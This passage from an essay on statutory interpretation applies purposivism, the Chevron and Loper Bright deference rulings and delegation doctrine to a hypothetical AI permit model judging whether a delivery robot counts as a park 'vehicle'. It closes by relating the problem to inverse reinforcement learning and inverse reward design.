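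### Purpose in courts outside the United States

Purposive reading is less controversial in much of the world. EU law exists in 24 official languages, all equally authoritative, so judges often cannot decide a case on the exact wording of one version. The EU's Court of Justice looks at a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. Lawyers call this approach teleological, from the Greek for an end or goal. EU regulations also open with numbered recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons, but the Court has held that recitals are not binding and cannot justify departing from the provisions themselves.

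That last limit has not always constrained the Court much. An EU regulation entitles passengers to a fixed payment when an airline cancels their flight. For delays, its articles provide only help such as meals and, after five hours, a refund. In *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009) the Court held that passengers who arrive three or more hours late can claim the payment too. It relied on the aim of protecting passengers, on a recital that mentioned long delays, and on the principle of equal treatment, since passengers on delayed flights lose time much as those on cancelled flights do. The result is sensible, but the articles contain no right to compensation for delay.

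British judges have been more cautious, and generally refused to consult parliamentary debates until *Pepper v Hart* (1993). In that case, teachers at a private school had sent their sons there for a fifth of the usual fees, and owed tax on the "cost" of this benefit to the school. That could mean either the small extra expense of filling an empty place or an equal share of everything the school spent, which was several times as much. While Parliament was considering the bill in 1976, the responsible minister had told members that teachers would pay tax only on the extra expense. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed judges to use such statements if the legislation is ambiguous, obscure or absurd in its effect, and the statement is clear and comes from a minister or another promoter of the bill.

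These conditions partly address the worry that someone will plant a convenient remark in the record. An ordinary councillor's remark about robots would not count, but the councillor who proposed the ordinance could still plant one. Lord Mackay, the only judge to oppose the new rule, objected mainly to the cost of making lawyers search the debates in every case. Language models have removed most of that cost, but the temptation to keep searching until something helpful turns up remains.

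Some legislatures have prescribed how to interpret their statutes. Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, readers are to prefer the interpretation that best achieves an act's purpose, and Canadian provinces have similar provisions. The textualist objection that nobody enacted the purpose is much weaker there, because the legislature did enact an instruction to look for it. A permit model should check for such a provision in its jurisdiction before it adopts any general theory of interpretation.

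### The method at work in *King v. Burwell*

The purposivists described here would not agree on every detail, but most of them could accept this procedure:

1. Collect evidence of purpose from the preamble, the structure of the act, the problem that prompted it and, where the courts allow it, the legislative history.
2. State the purpose.
3. Choose the reading of the disputed words that best serves it.
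4. Check that the words can bear that reading.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *King v. Burwell* (2015) is a good test because each step matters and the last is uncertain. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required every state to set up an exchange, a marketplace where people could buy health insurance. If a state did not, the federal health secretary had to establish "such Exchange" there. The act also provided tax credits for people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015, 34 states had left the job to the federal government.

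Four residents of Virginia, one of those states, did not want to buy insurance. The act did not require people to have it if it would cost them more than 8% of their income, as it would have for these four without the credits. They argued that a federal exchange was not "established by the State", so nobody who used one could receive a credit.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, began with the problem Congress had tried to solve. In the 1990s several states had barred insurers from refusing sick people or charging them more. Healthy people then waited until they fell ill before buying insurance, so premiums rose and more healthy people stayed out. In Washington State premiums went up 78% in three years, and 17 of the 19 private insurers had left by 1999. Massachusetts broke the cycle in 2006 by also requiring people to have insurance and giving tax credits to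 help them pay for it, and Congress copied all three measures.

Roberts conceded that the challengers' reading of the phrase was more natural on its own, but he looked elsewhere in the act for signs that Congress had used it loosely. The words "such Exchange" suggested that the federal substitute was meant to be the same thing as the state's exchange. Congress had defined a "qualified individual" as someone living in "the State that established the Exchange". Read naturally, that definition would leave federal exchanges with no qualified customers, yet Congress had required every exchange to offer plans to qualified individuals. It had also required every exchange to provide a calculator showing the price of insurance after the credits. Roberts concluded that the phrase was ambiguous.

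Roberts then compared the effects of the two readings. In 2014 about 87% of buyers on federal exchanges had tax credits, and without them nearly all would have been exempt from the duty to buy insurance. One study predicted that premiums would rise by 47% and enrolment would fall by 70%, and another predicted a 35% rise in premiums and a 69% fall in enrolment. Only the restrictions on insurers would still apply fully, and such restrictions had gone wrong in the 1990s. Roberts found it implausible that Congress had meant this. He also doubted that Congress would have put such an important limit deep inside a formula for calculating the size of a credit. He ruled that the credits were available in every state.

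Antonin Scalia's dissent, which Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Healthcare Tax Credit Regs* (2015) reprints in full, disputes every step of the majority's argument. He wrote that the majority's reading gave the words "by the State" no effect in seven places. He answered the point about qualified individuals with the example of a university that tells its professors to consider graduate students when they set office hours. A professor who teaches only undergraduates would ignore the instruction, and nobody would conclude that "graduate students" must include undergraduates.

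Scalia's argument about purpose was even stronger. "No law pursues just one purpose at all costs", he wrote, repeating the lesson of *Rodriguez*. Congress wanted working insurance markets, but it also wanted states to run the exchanges, which was expensive and troublesome. Limiting the credits to state exchanges would give states a reason to run them. If refusing were as harmful as Roberts feared, most states would presumably run exchanges, and Congress would get both things it wanted. Roberts replied that Congress had created the federal exchanges because it expected some states to decline. Scalia accepted that, but saw no sign that Congress had expected many to.

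He also had evidence that Congress could tolerate an unstable market. Federal officials had at first read the same act as imposing the restrictions on insurers in American territories such as Guam, where nobody had to buy insurance. The markets there fell into turmoil. The officials told the territories to ask Congress for help, and changed their reading only a year later. This counts against Roberts's argument, though he could say that the territories' situation came from two conflicting definitions of "State" and that Congress had never clearly chosen it.

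Opinions on *King v. Burwell* still tend to follow opinions on the Court's method of interpretation. Dorf (2015), in *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"*, finds Roberts's reasoning persuasive. Adler and Cannon, in *King v. Burwell and the Triumph of Selective Contextualism*, stress that the Court conceded the plain meaning of the operative words and that Congress had defined "State" to exclude the federal government.

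Roberts seems to have the better account of what Congress was trying to do. An incentive works only if the people it is aimed at know about it, and Congress would hardly have hidden a threat to the states in a tax formula. His argument is weaker at the fourth step. "Established by the State" can mean "established by the State or by its federal stand-in" only if the reader relies heavily on the rest of the act, and a purposivist who took the fourth step strictly could have voted with Scalia. Roberts also excused the wording by noting that Congress had written key parts of the act behind closed doors and had created three different sections numbered 1563. An AI system should be wary of copying that argument, because careless drafting is common and a model that discounted the words wherever it found careless drafting would be bound by few statutes.

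### The robot and the level of generality

For the delivery robot, the permit model would start with the ordinance's opening words about quiet and safety. Suppose the council's minutes also show that it passed the ban because delivery vans had been using the park as a shortcut and one had knocked down a child. The purpose would then be to protect visitors from the noise and danger of vehicles. The robot is silent and moves at walking pace, so reading "vehicle" to exclude it serves this purpose without blocking a harmless delivery. The word allows that reading, which is probably the better textualist one too, so the model would grant the permit.

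It would still refuse a silent electric car, because the car could hurt someone. A purpose can widen a word's meaning as well as narrow it. In *Corkery v Carpenter* (1951), English judges held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under an act of 1872, so police could lawfully arrest a man who was drunk in charge of one. The act targeted drunk people with transport on the highway, including him. But he may not have known that his bicycle counted as a carriage, which is why Hart and Sacks wanted clear words before a court punishes anyone.

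The robot gets its permit because of how the model stated the purpose. It could have written something else:

| Statement of the purpose | Decision on the robot |
|---|---|
| Protect visitors from the noise and danger of vehicles | Approve, because it is silent and slow |
| Give visitors a place to relax without watching for traffic | Refuse, because people would have to look out for it and step around it |

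Both statements fit the words "for the quiet and safety of visitors". The second is broader, because it counts the effort of staying safe as well as the risk of injury. Lawyers call the choice between such statements the level-of-generality problem. A broader purpose doesn't always mean a stricter rule. If the model chose a still broader purpose, such as "make the town pleasant to live in", it might approve the robot again, because robots could replace some of the vans on the streets outside. A model that already leaned toward one answer could choose a level of generality that supported that answer, then follow the rest of the procedure without error.

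This differs from the dispute in *King*, where Scalia pointed to a second purpose alongside the first. But Roberts also chose a level of generality when he wrote that Congress had passed the act to improve insurance markets. When the purpose is stated that broadly, almost any reading that keeps premiums down will look like what Congress wanted.

Purposivists reply that the text rules out most of the levels. The right statement of purpose should explain both what the council banned and what it left alone. "Keep cars out" is too narrow, since the council wrote "vehicle". "Make the town pleasant" is too broad, because it gives no reason for a rule about vehicles in one park. "Give visitors a place to relax" is also too broad, since the council still allows dogs and footballs, which visitors have to watch for too. Protection from noisy and dangerous vehicles explains both the ban and its limits,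 and it fits the fact that vans prompted the ban. That purpose favours approving the robot.

Purposivists can also say that textualists face the same problem without admitting it. Scalia and Garner suggest that "vehicle" means a sizeable wheeled conveyance, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose size and wheels as the features that matter without some idea of what the ban is for. A purposivist at least has to write down her idea of the purpose, so the applicant can dispute it.

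The reply works well against extreme statements of the purpose but less well against neighbouring ones, because the dogs and footballs show only that the council did not pursue relaxation at all costs. It also assumes that the purpose does not change. *Purposes in Law and in Life* connects purposivism with research on how people attribute purposes to ordinary objects. If the owner of a bread knife has used it for ten years to open parcels, people could reasonably say it is for cutting bread or for opening parcels. Similarly, if the town has come to value the park as the one place without deliveries, a model has to decide whether that is now part of what the ban is for. Barak would give this newer purpose more weight as the ordinance ages.

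### Principles and decided cases

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a different way to choose among purposes. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that a judge should look for principles that fit the existing law well enough and, if several do, choose those that show the law in its best moral light. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

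Hart and Sacks could reach that result by asking what reasonable legislators would have wanted. Dworkin thought the principle was already part of the law because it helped to justify so much of the rest, so he did not need the legislators to have had any purpose about murderous heirs.

On this view, the permit model should choose whichever of its two statements makes the town's law more defensible. But the townspeople may disagree about which one does. Some will care most about peaceful parks and others about cheap deliveries to people who cannot leave home, and they elected a council to settle such disagreements. A judge who gets the morality wrong has at least argued it in public under her own name, and a higher court can reverse her. A permit model would apply moral views it acquired in training to thousands of applications, most of which no court will ever see.

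Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, accepts that values must enter interpretation somewhere and asks how to constrain them. He argues that judging has the same structure as AI alignment, the work of getting models to conform to human values. Judges and models both extend patterns from past examples to new situations, and both need further guidance when several answers fit those examples equally well. He therefore connects Dworkin's principles with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against a written list of principles. He also connects Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with case-based training methods, in which a model compares a new situation with ones that people have already decided. He proposes to guide models by combining rules or principles with cases.

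Combining principles with past decisions helps the model judge how broadly to read a rule's purpose. Suppose the parks department has admitted a mobility scooter and refused an ice-cream van that promised to switch off its engine. Given only the principle "protect visitors from noise and danger", the model could admit or refuse the robot. The van's case makes refusal look more likely, because the van would have been silent and perhaps the department's real concern was trade. But if the department refused the van because it would have had to drive past the playground, the decision supports the original principle and has no bearing on the robot's permit. So the model needs the reasons as well as the outcomes, which is why Caputo stresses that a judge's reasons inform whoever decides the next case.

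Sunstein has emphasised that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Five councillors might all agree to allow a scooter into a park and keep out a van, yet disagree about what the park is for. A model that reasons from cases can use their agreement about the decisions.

Caputo also compares legal precedent with a model's training data, but the analogy is loose. A precedent counts because a court with the right authority decided it, and lower courts must follow it even if they think it wrong. Training data has no such ranking. A model may have been trained on more angry columns about delivery robots than rulings on vehicles, but an opinion's frequency gives it no legal weight. A permit office that wanted to use Caputo's idea should give the model a file of relevant decisions, marked with who made each one and why, and test separately whether the model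 applies a stated purpose consistently across many applications. The office should also keep the model's own unreviewed approvals out of that file, so that a mistake about one robot isn't treated as evidence of what the council wanted when the next application arrives.

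## Treating gaps as decisions given to someone else

The ordinance may not answer some questions, because the council left the choice to another body. Textualists and purposivists usually assume that it has an answer on delivery robots, and disagree about how to find it. If the model keeps searching for an answer that the ordinance doesn't contain, it will produce one of its own and attribute it to the council, so it first needs to identify who may decide.

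A legislature delegates when it gives such a choice to someone else, and individuals delegate too. A user who asks an assistant to book "somewhere nice for dinner" may have no restaurant in mind, so the assistant picks one based on what it knows of the user's tastes. A legislature usually leaves its open choices to an agency, a minister or the courts, and the model reading the statute may have no authority to make them.

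### Why legislatures leave choices open

Justice Elena Kagan described several causes of gaps in her dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Sometimes legislators want specialists to decide. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to regulate "biological products", including proteins, so somebody has to decide when a chain of amino acids is a protein. Kagan didn't know many judges who would feel confident doing so. Other gaps come from sloppy drafting or a lack of time, and some appear decades later, when a provision raises a question that nobody could have expected. Legislators may also disagree, and if neither side can win a majority for its own answer, both may accept vague words and hope the agency decides their way.

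In 1982 the political scientist Morris Fiorina suggested that legislators may also delegate to shift blame. They can take credit for a popular aim and leave an agency to impose the burdens. A council does something like this when it promises a quiet park and leaves the department to turn away the ice-cream vans.

What a reader can find depends on why the council left the gap. If the council wanted expert judgment, facts about how robots behave near children are relevant, and the council would presumably welcome them. If the council could not agree, the reader will find two preferences in the minutes and no majority for either. Such disagreement is also a problem for a system that treats vague words as noisy evidence of one fixed preference.

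One of Kagan's examples resembles the park example. Congress told two federal agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon and provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". The agencies had to weigh quiet against air tours to decide how many flights that allowed, over which parts of the canyon and at what hours. A dictionary is little help with this, and neither is the law's purpose, since everyone agrees that the purpose is quiet.

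### How American courts have read silence

For forty years federal courts treated an unclear statute as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to decide. The doctrine came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). Congress had told states with poor air to require permits for new or modified "major stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole plant as one source, so a factory could install a dirty machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. An environmental group argued that each machine was a separate source.

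The justices upheld the agency's rule using a two-step test. A court first used the normal tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judges would have chosen another. Nolo's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. (1984) Definition* explains that when Congress had expressly told an agency to fill a gap, the agency's rule stood unless it was arbitrary, capricious or manifestly contrary to the statute. The Court later justified this deference as a presumption about what Congress wanted when it left an ambiguity in a statute that an agency was to carry out.

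The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, and lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, said the Administrative Procedure Act requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law", including those that arise from unclear statutes. He denied that an ambiguity is a delegation, since many or perhaps most ambiguities are unintentional. When no agency is involved, judges work out the best reading of an unclear statute, and Roberts saw no reason for them to do less because an agency has a view.

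He accepted that Congress often does give agencies discretion, and described several ways in which it does so:

- Congress may tell an agency to define a term. A labour statute exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services", as the labour secretary's regulations define them.
- Congress may let an agency make rules that fill in the details of a scheme.
- Congress may use a flexible word. One statute directs the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

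When a statute gives an agency discretion, the court decides how far that grant extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. Before 2024, an agency's lawyers could rely on unclear text. Now they have to show that the best reading of the text gives their agency the choice.

It is hard to tell how much this changes in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* notes that courts remain free to conclude that a particular statute gave an agency discretion. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, list basic questions that the ruling left open, such as how judges should exercise their independent judgment and how much weight an agency's view deserves. (Mulvey was one of the winning side's lawyers, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the uncertainty.)

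It is also hard to tell a flexible word from one that is merely unclear. The Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" populations of a species, and officials had to decide whether Washington State's western gray squirrels, which lived apart from the others but did not differ much genetically, were one. "Distinct" could be a flexible word like "appropriate", which would leave the choice to the wildlife service, or an ordinary word with a best meaning, which a court would supply. Kagan thought the question depended more on knowledge of species than on the word's dictionary meaning, and she seems right. But Roberts could answer that a court can learn about squirrels from the service without letting it decide.

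The word "vehicle" raises the same difficulty. In 1944 the Court let the National Labor Relations Board decide whether newsboys were "employees", because Congress had given the board the main job of drawing that line. Whether a knee-high robot is a vehicle looks like a similar question, since it also requires applying a broad word to particular facts. Roberts treated the newsboys case as limited to decisions closely tied to an agency's fact-finding, and added that the Court had been far from consistent even about those.

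Neither ruling binds the town, because both concern federal agencies and states have their own rules on deference. The permit model would have to check which rule the town's state follows.

### How large a choice general words can give away

Even while *Chevron* was law, the justices would not presume that Congress had delegated the largest questions, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *King v. Burwell*, Roberts decided for himself whether the insurance tax credits were available in every state. He reached the same answer as the tax authorities but gave their reading no deference, because Congress would have delegated a question of such economic and political significance expressly, if at all. The Court has since relied on the doctrine to hold that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not allow the education secretary to cancel $430 billion of debt.

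The largest such dispute so far is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat may "regulate … importation". President Trump relied on these words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. By six votes to three, the Court held that the act does not authorise any tariffs. The act does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

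The six disagreed about whether they needed a special doctrine to reach that result. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion in which he demanded clear authorisation for such an extraordinary power. Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary reading was enough. She observed that the provision's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction make 99 possible powers, and that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. Gorsuch thinks the doctrine protects Congress's lawmaking power, so he asks for clear words even if another reading is tenable. For Barrett, it is part of reading in context, since a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

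The dissenters made a good textual point in a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*. They noted that nobody denied the president's power to ban all imports from a country in an emergency, and asked why he could not take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. I think many readers will find better evidence in how Congress acted when it clearly did delegate tariffs. It set limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days in one statute, which would have been pointless if the emergency act gave the president unlimited power to impose tariffs.

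A permit model can use Barrett's version without adopting Gorsuch's. The bigger the choice, the less likely it is that general words were meant to delegate it. A parks department with a power to "make rules" can presumably decide when the gates close, but it would be surprising if the same words let it lease the lawn to a delivery company as a depot.

A grant of power can also be clear but give the agency little guidance. Congress may not hand over its legislative power wholesale, so courts ask whether it supplied an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the contributions that the Federal Communications Commission collected from telecommunications companies to fund universal-service programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the challengers complained that the statute set no objective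 limit on the amount, and they wanted a cap or a fixed rate.

The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Kagan's majority opinion relied on the statute's direction to collect what was "sufficient" for the programmes, a word that rules out both too little and too much. According to FindLaw's summary, Congress did not need to set a number, even assuming the contributions were taxes. Kagan called the limits "ascertainable and meaningful guideposts", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. A vague word can therefore be a real instruction, because an official told to collect a sufficient sum has a target even though she has to work out the figure.

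The challengers in the case also said the commission had handed its power to a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, which helped to run the fund. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* page, the Court held that the commission had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. An AI model that works out what a department should charge or allow would be in much the same position as the company. The department can take the model's advice, but an official who signs whatever the model sends is arguably no longer making the decision.

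### Procedures as evidence of what the legislature wanted

A statute that leaves a decision to an agency may still set detailed procedures for making it. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) argued that these procedures reflect the wishes of the coalition that passed the law.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that a coalition of legislators writes procedures into a law at the start because the agency may later drift towards aims of its own. Monitoring the agency takes considerable resources, and correcting it may take a new majority that the old coalition can no longer assemble. If the agency must announce its plans and take comments, it can't present legislators with a finished policy. Affected groups also hear about the plan early and can complain to their representatives. The coalition can also decide who takes part and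 who has to prove what, which the three call stacking the deck.

Laws with similar aims can place the burden of proof on different parties. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to show that it is safe and effective. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Officials blocked many medicines and restricted very few chemicals. A reader who looked only at the two laws' stated aims, which both mention protecting people's health, would miss most of this difference.

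Procedures can also help Congress control an agency as circumstances change. If the law gives farmers a strong voice in an agency's decisions, the agency will respond when farmers want something different, without Congress having to pass another act.

The tariff statutes fit this account well. Under some of them, a trade commission has to investigate, hold public hearings and report before the president can act. For McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, the hearings are part of what Congress wanted, because they give importers and their customers a chance to object. A model's reading based only on the aim of protecting American industry would count the hearings as delay.

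The theory probably credits legislators with too much foresight. The Administrative Procedure Act applies the same notice and comment requirements to most federal agencies, so those requirements can't reflect the particular bargain behind each statute. Some procedures exist because people thought them fair. Whichever explanation is right, if the council requires the department to consult residents before it makes a rule, a model can conclude that a rule made without consulting them is not what the council asked for, even if the rule is sensible.

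This has no close equivalent when an assistant serves a single user. Someone who asks for a good restaurant, for example, rarely cares what order the assistant read the reviews in.

### Whether officials should read like judges

If the legislature gave a choice to an agency, the agency's officials may have good reason to read the statute differently from a court, as Mashaw argued in *Norms, Practices, and the Paradox of Deference* (2005). A judge is supposed to ignore the current government's wishes, but an official works under an elected president and may properly follow his directions within the law. Judges settle the disputes brought to them, while officials have a programme to run and should prefer readings that make it work. Agencies often help draft their own statutes and deal with the same committees for years, so Mashaw thinks they have more reason than courts to rely on legislative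 history. He also doubts that agencies should copy the judges' habit of avoiding any reading that raises a constitutional doubt, because an agency that did so routinely might fail to carry out what Congress enacted.

The paradox in his title is that a judge who defers to an agency may be accepting a reading she could not properly have reached herself, but if she insists that the agency use a judge's methods, she takes back the choice she was supposed to leave to it.

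*Loper Bright* resolves part of the paradox against the agencies. An official who gives an unclear word an energetic reading now risks being overruled by a judge who thinks another reading is best. Mashaw's argument still holds where a statute actually grants discretion, and there the judge asks only whether the official stayed within the grant and gave reasons.

For *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation*, Walker (2015) surveyed 128 people who draft federal rules, at seven executive departments and two independent agencies, about how they read statutes. *Chevron* was known by name to 94%, and 90% said it played a role in their drafting. Almost all (99%) thought Congress means agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, and more than half thought the same about major policy questions. About two in five agreed that an agency interprets more aggressively when it is confident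 that *Chevron* deference will apply, and another two in five somewhat agreed.

These are officials' own accounts of their work from before *Loper Bright*, so the figures may be different now. Officials who expected courts to uphold their readings found more room in the statutes. This last finding is still the most useful for a permit office, because people rarely admit to something so unflattering. A model may do something similar if it is told in its instructions that its decisions are final, and the office could test this by giving it the same applications with and without that instruction.

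It isn't obvious that the model should read the way Mashaw's official does. Voters can remove the politicians who direct an official, and she can lose her job. The case for giving her latitude depends partly on these checks, so the model isn't entitled to the same latitude just because it does her work. How far an official's orders or an agency's guidance should influence the model is a separate question.

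### What the permit model should do with a gap

The model should first read the text as carefully as a court would, because the text may settle a question even when the answer is hard to find. If the text still gives no clear answer, the model should consider whether the gap is a mistake, an open standard or a grant of authority to a named body.

| What the model has found | Typical signs | Who settles it | What the model does |
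|---|---|---|---|
| A drafting error | A reference to a section that does not exist | The council, or a court if people dispute the correction | Applies the correction if only one is plausible, and reports the error |
| An open standard | A word such as "reasonable", with no body named | The official who applies it, subject to review by a court | Proposes an answer with reasons, consistent with earlier decisions |
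| A grant to a named body | "As the department may define", or a power to make rules | That body, by the required procedure | Applies the body's rule if the grant covers it, or refers the question if there is no rule |

When a text appears to give a decision to another body, the model should also check whether the grant has limits, whether that body followed the required procedure, and whether the decision is too large to have been delegated in those words.

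The ordinance lets the parks department make rules. It doesn't specify the number of robots or their hours, and these are the easiest gaps to resolve because they are details of running a park, which the department may settle.

The meaning of "vehicle" is harder, because the council did not write "vehicles, as the department may define them". If the town's courts follow something like *Loper Bright*, a judge will decide what the word means and treat the department's view as informed advice. Textualist and purposivist readings both favoured leaving this robot outside the ban, so the model can reasonably treat that as the best reading. If the courts still follow something like *Chevron*, the department could decide that the ban covers the robot or that it doesn't, because both readings are permissible.

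The remaining question is whether the department can exempt things that clearly are vehicles, such as the gardeners' truck. The department's lawyers could argue that the council must have expected some exceptions, since nobody can maintain a park without heavy equipment. A critic would reply that the council could easily have added "except as the department allows". It seems fair to read the power to "make rules" as covering narrow exceptions that the park needs to function. A general exemption for commercial deliveries would undo much of the ban, and the power to make rules is a weak basis for that.

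For the delivery company's application, the model should therefore report that the ban probably does not cover the robot and that the department has not yet decided on what terms robots may use the paths. It should ask the department to decide about robots in general, and it can help by drafting a rule and setting out the alternatives. If the law requires an answer before the department acts, an official can issue a short-term permit with conditions.

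The model should not fill the gap one application at a time. Each approval might be reasonable, but after a hundred the town would have a policy on robots that nobody at the department had chosen and no resident had seen in draft. A human clerk could cause the same problem, but more slowly, so her colleagues would have longer to notice.

Referring a question takes time, and a department that received every doubtful case would soon stop reading them. The model should ask once about each kind of case and apply the answer to others of that kind.

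### Is the delegation a fiction?

Critics say that this approach invents a decision. If no councillor thought about robots, the council overlooked them rather than choosing to leave them to the department. Roberts called *Chevron*'s presumption a fiction, and Scalia, who supported the doctrine for years, had said the same in 1989. The objection resembles the textualists' complaint about purpose. It is also practical, since an agency would gain power whenever legislators drafted carelessly.

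Kagan replied that the presumption was a default rule, one of many that courts use. Courts also presume that a statute applies only inside the United States and not to past events, without asking whether Congress considered either point. Legislators know their statutes will have gaps, even if they can't say where, so they can have a general preference about who should fill them. Kagan thought they would usually prefer the agency, which knows the subject and answers to an elected president. She added that Congress had known about *Chevron* for decades and could have opted out in any statute, but she knew of only two in which it had.

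The first part of this reply is convincing. Someone who leaves a house-sitter in charge has decided who will deal with a burst pipe, even if neither of them expected one. The argument from Congress's silence is weaker, because Congress takes no action on most matters. If it left *Loper Bright* alone for forty years, Kagan's reasoning would imply that Congress approved of that decision too. Roberts also read the Administrative Procedure Act as setting a rival default rule, under which courts decide questions of law.

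Roberts and Kagan disagree about whether a court or an agency should settle an unclear statute, but neither position gives the choice to whoever reads the application first, which here is the permit model. Even if the council left the gap by accident, the model has no more right to fill it than if the council had left it on purpose.

The objection matters more when the model decides whether a gap exists. Scalia asked of *Chevron*, "How clear is clear?", and Roberts complained that one judge might see ambiguity everywhere while another never encountered it. A model could likewise see too much ambiguity and refer even prams to the department, or see none and set the town's policy on robots itself. The office can limit both faults by requiring the model to state its best reading, and its confidence in that reading, with every referral. Officials could then see which questions were open and which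 the model should have answered.

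## Inferring an objective as one would for a single user

A model that has to state its confidence in a reading of the ordinance needs a way to calculate it. AI researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the late 1990s, mostly for robots that serve one person. They treat whatever the person says or does as evidence of an aim the robot cannot observe. The robot weights several possible aims by how well each explains the evidence. A permit model could treat the ordinance as evidence of the council's aim in the same way.

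### Learning from what people do

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives the system a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function that person seems to be maximising.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two flaws in inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee itself, but a designer can easily fix that by telling the robot to maximise the person's reward. The flaw that is harder to fix is the assumption that people act as if no robot were watching. Someone who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where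 she keeps the spare coffee.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn and ask questions.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that takes this at face value may conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but a robot that expects her to be teaching it her preferences will make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

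People do seem to teach this way. In a user study in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants did better at a joint task with a robot that expected teaching than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One participant said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly.

Legislatures also teach readers what their rules are for. The words "for the quiet and safety of visitors" forbid nothing by themselves, and the council presumably included them to explain the bicycle ban. Someone who watched only what the town does would miss that explanation. If the wardens had ignored cyclists for years, an observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that the town doesn't mind bicycles, when it may just be short of wardens.

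### A stated goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written goal is only more evidence of what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that covers the terrain she expects, but the robot encounters lava, which she forgot to consider. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that simply maximises the score may drive into it.

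Inverse reward design rests on one assumption about Alice. She is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it leads to behaviour she would really approve of, in the situations she was considering. In symbols:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

It is easiest to read this from the inside out:

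- $\xi$ is a path the robot might take, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses.
- $w^*$ is the set of true weights, meaning how much Alice really cares about each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$, gives her true opinion of the path.
- $\tilde w$ is the set of weights she wrote down, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind when she wrote them.
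- $\pi$ gives the chance that the robot takes each path if it follows the written weights in that environment. $\mathbb{E}$ averages her true opinion over those paths.
- $\beta$ measures her skill. If it is zero, she picks weights at random and they reveal nothing. If it is high, she nearly always picks weights that work well.

The left-hand side is the chance that Alice would write these weights if her true aims were $w^*$. The robot needs the reverse, the chance that her true aims are $w^*$ given what she wrote, and gets it from Bayes' rule:

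$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

The last term is the prior, which records how likely each set of aims seemed before Alice wrote anything. The result is the posterior, the robot's view after reading her weights.

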